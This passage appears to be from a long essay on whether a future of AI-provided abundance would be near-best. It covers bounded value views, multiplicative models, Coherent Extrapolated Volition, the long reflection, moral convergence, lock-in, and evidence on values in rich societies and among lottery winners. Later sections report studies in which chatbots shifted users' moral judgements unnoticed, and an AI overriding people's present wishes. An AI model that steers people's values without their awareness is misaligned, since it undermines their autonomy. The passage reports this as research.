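A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter complained that the view could rank one person's first sweet above perfect bliss for any number of people, if the bliss was of a familiar kind. The formula does produce results like this. If one cell of a large grid already has 999 units of bliss, its brightness is 0.999, and another thousand units add only 0.0005. A new pleasure worth 0.001 in a distant dark cell adds about 0.001, twice as much, although the pleasure is a million times smaller. Such results still occur in MacAskill's preferred version, but only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies.

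Like other bounded views, this view also has trouble with suffering. If the badness of suffering has a limit, unlimited extra misery of a familiar kind could be acceptable for the sake of one barely good new life, and if it has no limit, tiny chances of vast suffering outweigh everything else. MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to draw the map. A world that satisfies everyone's present preferences could cover nearly everything that matters if friendship and love take up most of the map, but almost nothing if they take up a thousandth of it. MacAskill says we can treat the map's structure as a device for producing the moral verdicts we want, with no independent basis. Since whoever draws the map decides how much of it familiar goods cover, the score can't be independent evidence that those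 goods fall short.

Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, takes this criticism further in *Optimization and its Discontents*. It agrees that a varied future is better than one full of copies, but holds that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, as Mill argued in *On Liberty* when he defended "experiments in living". No theorist could work out in advance what is worth wanting, because the people who will discover it haven't lived yet. The essay quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow."

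This is a good reason to distrust the map, but it is also a reason not to rely on present preferences. If people learn what is worth wanting only by living, what they want now is a poor guide to the best future. People in the satisfied world could try as many experiments in living as they liked, but they might try few if they were comfortable and AI already supplied everything they asked for. Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others. Comparing futures requires some judgement about what they contain, even without a formula.

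### When one failure spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that missing one kind of good could matter a great deal, even in a world that did well in every other way. Their reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. They compare this to a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression, which may bring their wellbeing close to that of a typical person.

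Suppose someone gives the satisfied world 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on the diversity of its good experiences. Multiplying the scores gives about 0.08, while averaging them gives 0.78, so the result depends heavily on whether multiplication is the right rule. Multiplication fits the number of beings and how well each one lives, since either is worth nothing without the other. It fits diversity less well, because a free, happy world where everyone was much alike would surely be worth more than nothing.

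To see how often futures would go well if multiplication is right, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat each factor as a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and no connection between factors. With five factors, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The chance that the product exceeds 0.5 is

1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = ln 2 ≈ 0.693,

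which comes to about 0.08%.

Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the factors are independent. If every future instead had the same score x on all five, its value would be x⁵. Values would then average about 0.17 and exceed 0.5 only when x was above 0.87, which would happen 13% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the scale. With independent factors, even the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a product of only about 0.64. Measured against that future, the results are closer together:

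| | Independent factors | Perfectly correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Chance that the product exceeds 0.5 | 0.08% | 13% |
| Average, as a share of the best feasible future | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Chance of a mostly-great future | 0.6% | 13% |

Mostly-great futures are still about twenty times as likely when the factors are perfectly correlated as when they are independent. The true correlation is probably somewhere between these extremes, since a society that treats digital minds well is probably more likely to take animal suffering seriously too. Even an occasional common cause makes a large difference. If there is a 20% chance that society handles all such questions well and scores 0.9 on every factor, the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 is at least 20%, because the product in that case is 0.59.

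Some factors may trade off against each other instead. With fixed resources, more people may mean less for each. If one factor is x and another is 1 − x, their product cannot exceed 0.25.

The result also depends on the range of each factor. If the worst realistic score on each were 0.5, and scores were spread evenly from there to 1, the average product of five independent factors would be 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. The model is therefore better for showing how a few flaws could ruin a future than for estimating how likely that is. It also treats the scores as random, as if nobody tried to improve the weakest factor.

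### Goods that could never appeal to us

An optimist can also deny that unwanted goods are good for the people who don't want them. Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that something is good for a person only if they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware of it. He thought it an "intolerably alienated" view of someone's good to include things that could never engage them. If no amount of experience would make a new kind of bliss appeal to anyone in the satisfied world, then on this view they lose nothing by going without it.

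Railton's condition depends on what would attract people if they understood the options, rather than on what they want now, so it excludes less than it first seems to. A woman who gave up music at ten and would have loved the cello is still missing something good for her. And if someone refuses the experience machine mainly because it is unfamiliar, their refusal doesn't settle whether it would be good for them.

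The condition is a stronger objection to the value of variety. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that moving from a world of copies to a varied one makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. The reader cited Nick Bostrom's view that we should ask of a utopia "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at. MacAskill can answer that a world may be better without being better for anyone, but people who reject this have no reason to count missing variety as a loss.

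The hardest cases are goods that people could appreciate only after their minds had changed a great deal. Giving a six-year-old everything she asks for might leave out mathematics and romantic love, but these can still be good for her because she will grow into someone who wants them. An adult might likewise grow, over centuries, into someone who loves things no human can now imagine. If she remained the same person, Railton's condition may allow those things to count as good for her now. If the changes in effect replaced her with someone else, those things would be good only for her successor. Whether a world that satisfies everyone's present preferences is worse without that successor then depends on whether creating new flourishing beings makes a world better.

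## Judge whether reflection would lead people to better aims

Besides comfort, most people want to know the truth, to hear about their mistakes and to do what is right. This gives the optimist a strong reply to the objections so far. If people in the satisfied world treated digital minds badly, or had never heard of the best things in life, satisfying their wish to learn would show them the problem, and satisfying their wish to do right would lead them to fix it. As their wants improved, AI would meet the improved wants, and the world would keep getting better until it was close to the best. Any galaxies they had left unused would still be available once they knew how to use them well.

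Reflection could lead people to better aims even if nobody alive today knows what the best future is like. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares the best futures to aeroplanes. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. Likewise, the rarity of the best futures matters much less if people are trying to reach one and can correct their mistakes.

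But people can want to do good without aiming at the good as such. Alice might give to the poor, believe that nothing she could do is better, and keep giving to them even if she learned that something else was better. More information would make her better at helping the poor without giving her any new aims. To aim at the good as such, she would have to want whatever is best and be ready to change her plans when she learned what that is. The optimist's reply depends on many people aiming at the good in this second way.

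### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI could do much of this learning on people's behalf. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would have asked for that box if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have asked for with that knowledge.

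The proposal extends the idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed. The AI could therefore overrule a strong present desire. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would conclude that Fred would not want the murder if he knew more and were more like the person he hopes to become.

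Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, so the distance there is short. When the distance is long, people would not understand their own extrapolated wishes. A strong, clear wish in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen, and steering humanity towards one specific future would take the most.

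This caution is sensible, but it weakens the optimist's reply. If the best futures are rare and specific, they need the most agreement. Suppose people's extrapolated wishes agree on ending disease and poverty but not on what to do with 20 billion galaxies. The AI would end disease and poverty and leave the galaxies alone, which is roughly the world we would get by satisfying everyone's present preferences.

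But Yudkowsky didn't offer this as a final plan for the world. He wanted the AI to find out which plan people would choose, and to replace itself or shut down if they would rather not have such a system. He also noted in the essay that part of it had gone out of date within two days of his writing it.

### Taking time before deciding

People could also do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then take its time to consider which future it wants, and only then build it. He called the middle stage the long reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths for it, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "a million years", which is only a five-thousandth of the time the Sun has left.

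*For A Deep Reflection* argues for pausing to reflect before settling other stars. If people had settled them a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they went today they might take factory farming. According to the essay, the pause could be short, because AI might before long make more progress in a few years than people could in a thousand. The essay also argues that anyone who thinks extra reflection wouldn't improve the decision should probably want less reflection than we do now, since it would be a coincidence if the present amount were exactly right.

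That is a good answer to people who think we already reflect enough, but a weaker one to a reader who commented that reasoning without evidence goes wrong. Each step of an argument may contain a mistake, so a long argument that nobody checks against experience probably contains some. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps has no mistakes only about 37% of the time. The reader thought people should reflect while they expand into space, but people who settle a galaxy badly may not be able to undo it.

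Critics also doubt that the stages can come in that order. Making humanity safe probably requires large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and changes to the human mind, the same decisions people would be reflecting on. Liberals also worry about who would stop everyone else from acting in the meantime. MacAskill's newer idea, "viatopia", avoids some of this by dropping the separate stage. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he recommends getting society into a state from which it can steer itself towards something truly good. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, because it fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiments.

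### Five conditions

Whichever method people use, satisfying their wish to learn and do right leads to a near-best future only if:

1. they want to reflect on their aims, and do so;
2. they converge on the same view;
3. that view is right;
4. they act on it;
5. nothing fixes the future before they finish.

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is the product of their separate chances:

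| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

So someone could think each condition fairly likely and still expect reflection to fail. But the conditions probably aren't independent. Suppose society has a 60% chance of becoming thoughtful and cooperative, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 36%, compared with 17% if they were independent.

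If reflection fails, people still have a world that satisfies their present preferences. On a bounded view that values this world at 0.5, a 36% chance of successful reflection gives an expected value of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. On a linear view, this world is worth almost nothing, so the expected value is only about 0.36. Optimists who accept that abundance alone isn't enough therefore depend most on reflection succeeding.

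### Whether people want to reflect

In the satisfied world, people would have plenty of free time and an endlessly patient AI to help them think. *Viatopia and Buy-In* adds that most people are satisficers, who stop wanting more once their main needs and desires are met. Advanced AI could easily keep them content, leaving humanity free to move on to deep reflection.

Contentment could just as easily keep people from reflecting. People who are content with a good enough life may also be content with good enough opinions, and if they feel that nothing is wrong, they have little reason to spend years examining their aims.

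In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about this condition. They suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, would expect their views to survive it, or would see their more reflective self as an unwelcome stranger. Others would accept only reflection that left certain beliefs alone, such as a religion or a special concern for biological humans. Politicians already choose advisers in this way, hiring people to help carry out their worldview and not to tell them it is wrong.

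AI could still explain its arguments to anyone willing to listen, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If the priest listens and disagrees, the AI has to choose between what he wants and what he would want after more thought. Yudkowsky thinks that friends should stop at that point, because people are too prone to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good". He doesn't think an all-powerful AI can follow the same rule, because it would then grant wishes that kill the people who make them. But an AI that overrules people's present wishes is no longer just satisfying their present preferences, which the optimist said would be enough.

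This part of the argument is based on impressions. Most people care about being right, and a woman who learns that her favourite charity achieves nothing will usually switch to another. It is less clear that she would stop caring about her own country, species or children because of an argument.

### Whether they would end up in the same place

Many people seem to take convergence for granted. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people, including some who doubt that morality is objective, think that even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of a near-best future.

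The case for convergence starts from the fact that a lot of moral disagreement comes from factual disagreement or faulty reasoning. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would see the mistake if someone pointed it out. AI should be good at correcting both kinds of error. It might also be better at ethics than we are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. With enough computing power, each person could also run billions of simulations of their own reflection, from different starting points, and see where they led.

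People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this tells us little about where reflection would lead, because these serve almost any aim. People can also come to agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement produced by pressure might not survive in a world where nobody needs anyone else's approval.

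People have not done much reflecting yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who have only just set off from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by ten degrees, they are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. However, the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards one destination, and people who believe in convergence think that good arguments do draw people together.

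The more troubling problem is that ethics has many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic don't seem to settle. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has ever had, and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. People with other views would also have to decide how to trade one good against another and how quickly the value of each good levels off as its amount grows. If there were only ten such questions, each with two answers, and people's starting points made each answer as random as a coin flip, the chance of two people agreeing on all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

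The argument from free parameters partly depends on a fussy view, on which even a slightly wrong answer loses most of the value. If value instead declines gradually around each person's ideal, two people who differ slightly over the best kind of joy could each be happy with the other's future. Someone who holds this easygoing view can therefore accept a good deal of disagreement.

### Which reflection to trust

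It is also not obvious how people should reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view, but he can't find a neutral way to say which version is the ideal one.

Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn her into an egoist. If she reads it, she will think it showed her the truth; otherwise she will think of it as brainwashing. Should her idealised self have read it? Full information seems to require reading everything, but her resulting aims might also depend on the order in which she reads, since a book that would convert her at twenty might not do so at forty.

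Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to him. It tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Letting people choose their own method of reflection doesn't solve this, because they are as confused about methods as about everything else and can choose badly. Asking their idealised selves to choose the method is circular, because we would first have to know which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith ends up treating such selves as possible advisers. People can consult as many as they like, but they still have to decide which to listen to.

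If he is right, a wish to be corrected doesn't favor any particular aims until someone decides who should do the correcting. Reflection could still rule out many aims. Carlsmith expects, for example, that none of the selves he could plausibly become would want to torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things. Such agreement might well prevent disasters, but people couldn't learn from it which of the many decent futures was ten times better than the rest.

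### Whether the shared view would be right, and whether people would act on it

If people converged on a wrong moral view, they could lose nearly all of the future's potential value. *For A Deep Reflection* compares the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, with a critical-level view, which adds up only how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some threshold. Suppose a trillion people each have a wellbeing of 0.5 and the threshold is 1. This world's value is plus 500 billion on the total view and minus 500 billion on the critical-level view. If humanity converged on the total view and the critical-level view was right, people could fill the universe with such lives, believing the result was very good when it was equally bad.

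Whether "right" means anything here depends on whether moral realism is true. Realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both realism and its denial, antirealism, make it hard for people to converge on the right view and act on it.

If moral realism is true, there is a moral truth that people who reason well could converge on. But that truth might be strange and very far from what they already want. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn the truth, just as many of us would rather not hear a lecture about how much we should give to charity. Other philosophers think that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care. If they are right, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before.

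If antirealism is true, the right view for each person is closer to what that person already wants, or would want after reflecting in a way they endorse. That view is much easier to act on, but different people have little reason to end up with the same one.

Illustrative numbers show how much this matters:

| | Chance of converging on the right view | Chance of acting on it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
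| If realism is true | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| If antirealism is true | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Equal odds of each | 50% | 50% | 16% |

If the two conditions were independent, the last figure would be 25%. A thoughtful society is more likely to meet several conditions at once, but these two are negatively correlated, because whatever makes people agree also makes the answer less likely to appeal to them.

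The dilemma has a gap. If people who feel a great joy can tell directly that it is good, then realism would be true, and the truth would be attractive to anyone who had felt that joy. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but have little confidence in it. It is also hard to apply to joys that no human mind can have.

They also doubt a popular middle position, that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human nature seems too vague to settle every free parameter, so something else would have to make people converge, such as the strength of the arguments, and that would probably make other minds converge too. This is persuasive if the target is as small as they think, but if it is larger, what humans share might be enough.

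Philosophers have reflected more than anyone else, and they still disagree about what makes a life go well and whether adding happy people makes the world better. This is evidence that reflection wouldn't easily bring people to agree. It isn't decisive, because a forty-year career is nothing like a million years of thought with AI, and philosophers may get more attention for disagreeing than for agreeing.

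Much past moral progress happened because the people who suffered protested, organised and argued, so it may not show that people eventually get things right on their own. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of that. People who never come to exist can't either, and neither can willing digital servants. People would have to notice these cases through reflection, without pressure from those affected.

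Abundance might make it easier to act on good values. Selfish wants tend to level off faster than altruistic ones, so a rich enough person with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it. Billionaires don't yet do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. But this is weak evidence about much richer people, because a weak wish to do good might not affect anyone's spending until they were far richer than any billionaire. The want that ends up dominating a very rich person's spending also might not be a good one. It could be a wish to spread an ideology or build shrines to oneself.

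### What happens when people think again

Researchers can't run a long reflection, but they can study how people's judgements change after a few minutes of thought or discussion. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, for example by asking them to analyse their reasons for holding a value or by making them dissatisfied with themselves. The effects were small to medium, and researchers could still detect a change four weeks after one half-hour intervention.

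People's aims can change without improving. In Rahman and colleagues' study, chatbots played the role an optimist would give AI, acting as thinking partners for up to ten minutes with instructions not to advocate any values or recommend a decision. Participants then shifted briefly towards personal interests, mainly because they gave more weight to the values that psychologists call self-enhancement, such as personal success. Their opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted. Nobody had intended the effect, and a person reflecting with such a partner every day probably wouldn't notice it.

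Good arguments may not be what changes people's minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), researchers showed 1,269 people advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. This counts against the idea that reflection works by exposing people to better reasons, though a single answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence about the effects of years of thought.

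There is similar evidence from the study in which Teng and colleagues had a chatbot push people's moral ratings up or down. The ratings moved, but people found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. Their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently. One might expect a person who had really come to understand an act better to reconsider the punishment too. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgement, and that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the ratings of immorality.

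There is some evidence on the other side. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to think carefully about large and small populations, their answers moved towards the total view, as they might if snap judgements about big numbers are mistaken. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that chatbots may encourage deeper reflection because they reason systematically and consistently and adapt to the person. That seems plausible for someone who wants to think a problem through, and it is consistent with the finding that the same person is easily swayed.

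Reflecting in a group rather than alone can change the result, even when only AI models take part. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), AI models rated how acceptable certain decisions were, some alone and some after trying to reach a consensus with others. The groups gave more utilitarian answers. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate what people would want if they had grown up together, while other designs would have each person reflect separately. If people respond to group discussion as the models did, the choice between these designs would influence what humanity ended up valuing.

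These experiments don't show what a person would think after a century with an honest adviser, but they do suggest being careful about agreement. If everyone reflected with the same AI service, the AI might lead them all to the same view, which would satisfy the second condition without making the third any more likely. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if people who had used different advisers and started from different traditions reached the same answer independently.

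### Choices that come too early

Lock-in happens when a decision or event fixes the future so firmly that later generations can't change it, even if they know better. Extinction is the clearest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a future shaped by competition rather than by anyone's choices, and false ideas so catchy that people who adopt them never give them up. Or the people in charge when the most important decisions arise may make them before anyone has finished thinking. A world that satisfied everyone's present preferences might be especially prone to lock-in if contented people asked their AI systems to keep everything as it was.

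How long reflection takes therefore matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that something locks in a poor future. A thousand-year reflection would have only a 37% chance of finishing before that happened, and a ten-thousand-year reflection would have almost none. If AI could do the work in ten years, the chance would be 99%. This is the best argument for a fast, AI-assisted reflection. The drawback is that people would have less time to check whether the AI was leading them astray. The alternative is to reduce the yearly risk first, but critics say this involves irreversible choices.

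Delay could also help good values prevail. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow over time. However, this process is slow, and it favors anyone who is patient, including people with terrible aims.

When MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. In his summary for Forethought, he notes that he is setting aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

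The increase comes mainly from the hope that some people will reflect their way to the right view and can then make deals with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think it unlikely that most people will reach that view. If every future were worth either 1 or nothing, and reflection were the only route to the best one, someone could arrive at MacAskill's average of 5–10% while thinking each of five independent conditions more likely than not, with a chance of about 55–63% each.

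## Compare what happened to values as societies grew rich

Experiments on reflection last minutes or weeks, but some societies have changed over a much longer period. After the Second World War, Western Europe grew rich so quickly that people who had known hunger raised children who never did. If people turn to better aims once their basic wants are met, there should be signs of it there. The test is imperfect because nobody in 1970 had anything like the abundance of the satisfied world, but it is the closest one available.

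### A theory of what people want next

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people attend most to their most important unmet need. A man lost in a desert thinks only about water. Once he has plenty, he looks for food, and once he has enough food he may start saving, and later buy things that impress his neighbours. Inglehart thought that many young middle-class Europeans had passed all these stages and took economic security for granted.

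In a 1977 book he split the theory into two hypotheses, which he restates in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008):

- **Scarcity:** nearly everyone wants freedom, but people put their most pressing needs first. When food and safety are scarce, those come top. In prosperous times, more people give priority to belonging, self-expression, and intellectual and aesthetic satisfaction.
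- **Socialisation:** people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in, and change little after they reach adulthood. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

Inglehart compares the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility, which the optimist also relies on, but adds that people who have enough of one thing start to want another. If he is right, satisfying everyone's present preferences would give people new ones, at least over generations. He calls the new priorities postmaterialist values. People who hold them rank self-expression, participation and quality of life above economic and physical security.

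### Four goals, two choices

To measure these values, survey firms asked over 10,000 people in six countries in 1970 to choose the two most desirable of four national goals. Two goals were materialist (keeping order and fighting rising prices) and two were postmaterialist (protecting free speech and giving people more say in political decisions). Inglehart made people choose because most value all four goals.

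Someone who picks both materialist goals scores 1, someone who picks both postmaterialist goals scores 3, and everyone else scores 2. A country's average is therefore 2 plus the share of postmaterialists minus the share of materialists. In Britain, 8% were postmaterialists and 36% were materialists, so the average was 2 + 0.08 − 0.36 = 1.72. If people had answered at random, materialists and postmaterialists would each have made up one-sixth of the population, and the average would have been 2.

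Four goals are not much to base a theory of human values on, but people's choices among them did predict other opinions. Averaged across the six countries, 71% of postmaterialists and 16% of materialists viewed student demonstrations favourably.

### What successive generations wanted

The young and the old gave very different answers:

| Country (1970) | Materialists, aged 16–24 | Postmaterialists, aged 16–24 | Materialists, aged 65+ | Postmaterialists, aged 65+ |
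|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20% | 29% | 44% | 5% |
| Belgium | 19% | 26% | 45% | 2% |
| Italy | 18% | 28% | 54% | 4% |
| France | 21% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| Germany | 21% | 23% | 56% | 2% |
| Britain | 25% | 14% | 50% | 5% |

Inglehart also checked whether the pattern fitted each country's economic history. Britain had been the richest of the six before the war, but afterwards it grew about half as fast as the others. The theory therefore predicts that older Britons would be unusually postmaterialist and that British generations would differ less. Both predictions held, although older Britons were only slightly more postmaterialist than older Dutch people. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups, measured as the fall in materialists plus the rise in postmaterialists, was 34 points in Britain, compared with 56 in Germany and 60 in Italy, the two countries where industry had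 grown fastest. Young Italians, however, were much more postmaterialist than their country's income would suggest.

One survey can't show whether the young had lastingly different values or would become materialists as they aged. Inglehart later followed each group of birth years from 1970 to 2006. None became more materialist overall as its members aged, and most ended up slightly more postmaterialist. Meanwhile the oldest groups died. In the early 1970s materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one across the six countries, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly more numerous. In the United States, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by three to one at the start and were outnumbered two to one by the end.

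The shift then slowed. By 2006, postmaterialists outnumbered materialists by only about five percentage points in each of the four groups born since the war, and the youngest groups were no more postmaterialist than their parents' generation. Inglehart blames insecurity, since most people's real incomes had barely risen for two decades, governments had cut welfare, and many young people were out of work. It is also possible that some people will always care most about order and prices, however safe they are. But in Sweden postmaterialists outnumbered materialists by five to one, which suggests that if postmaterialism has an upper limit, most countries have not reached it.

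### Doubts about the measure

The index is sensitive to inflation because one of its four goals is fighting rising prices. Someone who cares most about free speech may choose fighting rising prices in a year when food prices jump, which lowers her score from 3 to 2 even though her deeper values haven't changed. In Inglehart's data, every age group became more materialist when inflation was high and shifted back later.

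Unemployment causes the opposite problem, because none of the four goals is about jobs. Someone who fears losing his job while prices are stable has little reason to choose fighting inflation. He might choose giving people more say instead, and so look less materialist. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that rising unemployment could therefore make postmaterialism appear to spread.

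These are good reasons to distrust small year-to-year changes, but they don't easily explain the generation gap, because people of all ages faced the same economy when they answered, and the gap lasted for decades.

Education is harder to separate from growing up rich. In 1970, 61% of young Germans with a university education were postmaterialists, compared with 15% of those with only primary schooling, though the survey included just 28 young people with a university education. Inglehart treats schooling mainly as a sign that someone's parents were well off, but he accepts that universities may also teach students to value self-expression. Schooling can't explain all of the difference between generations, since only 2% of Germans over 65 with primary schooling were postmaterialists, compared with 15% of the young. But if teaching caused much of the shift, making everyone rich would not have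 the same effect unless people also wanted to be taught.

### Reversals

In a 2017 article about the "silent revolution in reverse", Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris argued that individual voters in rich countries back authoritarian populist parties mainly because cultural change and immigration make their country feel unfamiliar. They attributed the growth in support over thirty years to declining economic security. If both explanations are right, abundance would remove the economic insecurity but not the feeling of unfamiliarity. A voter who wants his country to be as it was in his childhood wants something that conflicts with what other people want, so the satisfied world would not give it to him.

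Recent surveys don't show a simple retreat. In *The 'democracy falling' narrative*, Puranen, Brunkert and colleagues (2025) used several decades of European values surveys to test what they regard as a stereotype, that voters in established democracies have turned reactionary. *Materialist and Postmaterialist Value Trajectories and Its Determining Factors* (2025) finds that in most of the 24 formerly communist countries it covers, people born in the 1990s hold postmaterialist values more strongly than their elders, especially in the better-off countries. Both findings fit Inglehart's theory. Evidence from Lithuania fits it less well. AlphaGalileo's *Young people are less liberal and courageous than previously thought, study finds* describes an analysis of 11,199 survey responses from 2010 to 2020, in which young Lithuanians leaned towards conservative values, though that study used a different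 survey with different questions.

The newest round of the World Values Survey, which has tracked attitudes around the world since 1981, began in 2024. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports the results for Greece, where interviewers questioned 1,200 people in spring 2025. After years of rising living costs, about 77% of Greeks named fighting price increases as the most pressing issue. Since 2017, support for a strong leader unchecked by parliament or elections had risen from 9% to 17.7%, and support for military government from about 6% to 14.5%. The share who thought university matters more for boys than for girls had doubled to 16%.

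Yet over the same eight years, Greeks became much more accepting of homosexuality and abortion. The share who would not want a gay neighbour fell from about a third to 19%. Fewer people thought that men should have priority for jobs when jobs are scarce.

Inglehart treats support for democracy, tolerance and gender equality as parts of one broad shift that comes with security. But in Greece they moved in different directions at the same time. This should worry anyone who hopes that rich societies will improve across the board, because growing tolerance on one question may be only weak evidence of progress on another.

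### What happens when people get money

Comparing generations can't isolate the effect of money on values, because people who grew up in richer times also had more schooling, different kinds of parents and television. Comparing lottery winners comes much closer, because the amount each person wins is random.

In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues surveyed 3,362 players of Swedish lotteries five to 22 years after the draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The invitation to take part didn't mention lotteries, so that people wouldn't be thinking about their winnings when they answered.

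| Attitude | Estimated effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on wealth, property, inheritance and capital income | +0.044 |
| Placing oneself further to the political right | +0.022 |
| Belief that hard work leads to success | −0.028 |
| Tolerance of seven morally disputed behaviours | +0.005 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 |

Only the first effect was statistically significant. The estimate for the disputed behaviours was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. At least in Sweden, then, winning $100,000 barely changes most of an adult's moral and political views, but it does make people slightly more opposed to these taxes. If the effect grew in proportion, winners of a million dollars would be about 0.44 standard deviations more opposed.

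Earlier studies point the same way. Brännlund and colleagues report that American winners of large prizes became more hostile to estate taxes. British winners became more likely to identify with right-wing parties, according to Oswald and Powdthavee's *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*

A lottery prize arrives once, and many players were never poor. In the American trial described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, non-profit organisations instead paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found that the larger payments left people's political preferences, participation, trust in government and support for democracy largely unchanged. Recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards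 their own and other racial groups, and they rated their state governor more favourably. The researchers suspect that a better mood influenced these answers.

There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society. This fits poorly with the idea that people turn to higher things when they worry less about money, but the payments stopped after three years, so recipients had good reason to keep thinking about work.

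These experiments make simple comparisons of rich and poor look unreliable. In *Luxury goods*, a survey of 1,200 American voters, the highest income group gave social issues 13% more relative weight than the lowest did when choosing a candidate. This doesn't show that becoming rich leads people to vote on their values. Richer Swedes are also much more likely to vote, but Brännlund and colleagues found that winning the lottery doesn't make people more likely to vote.

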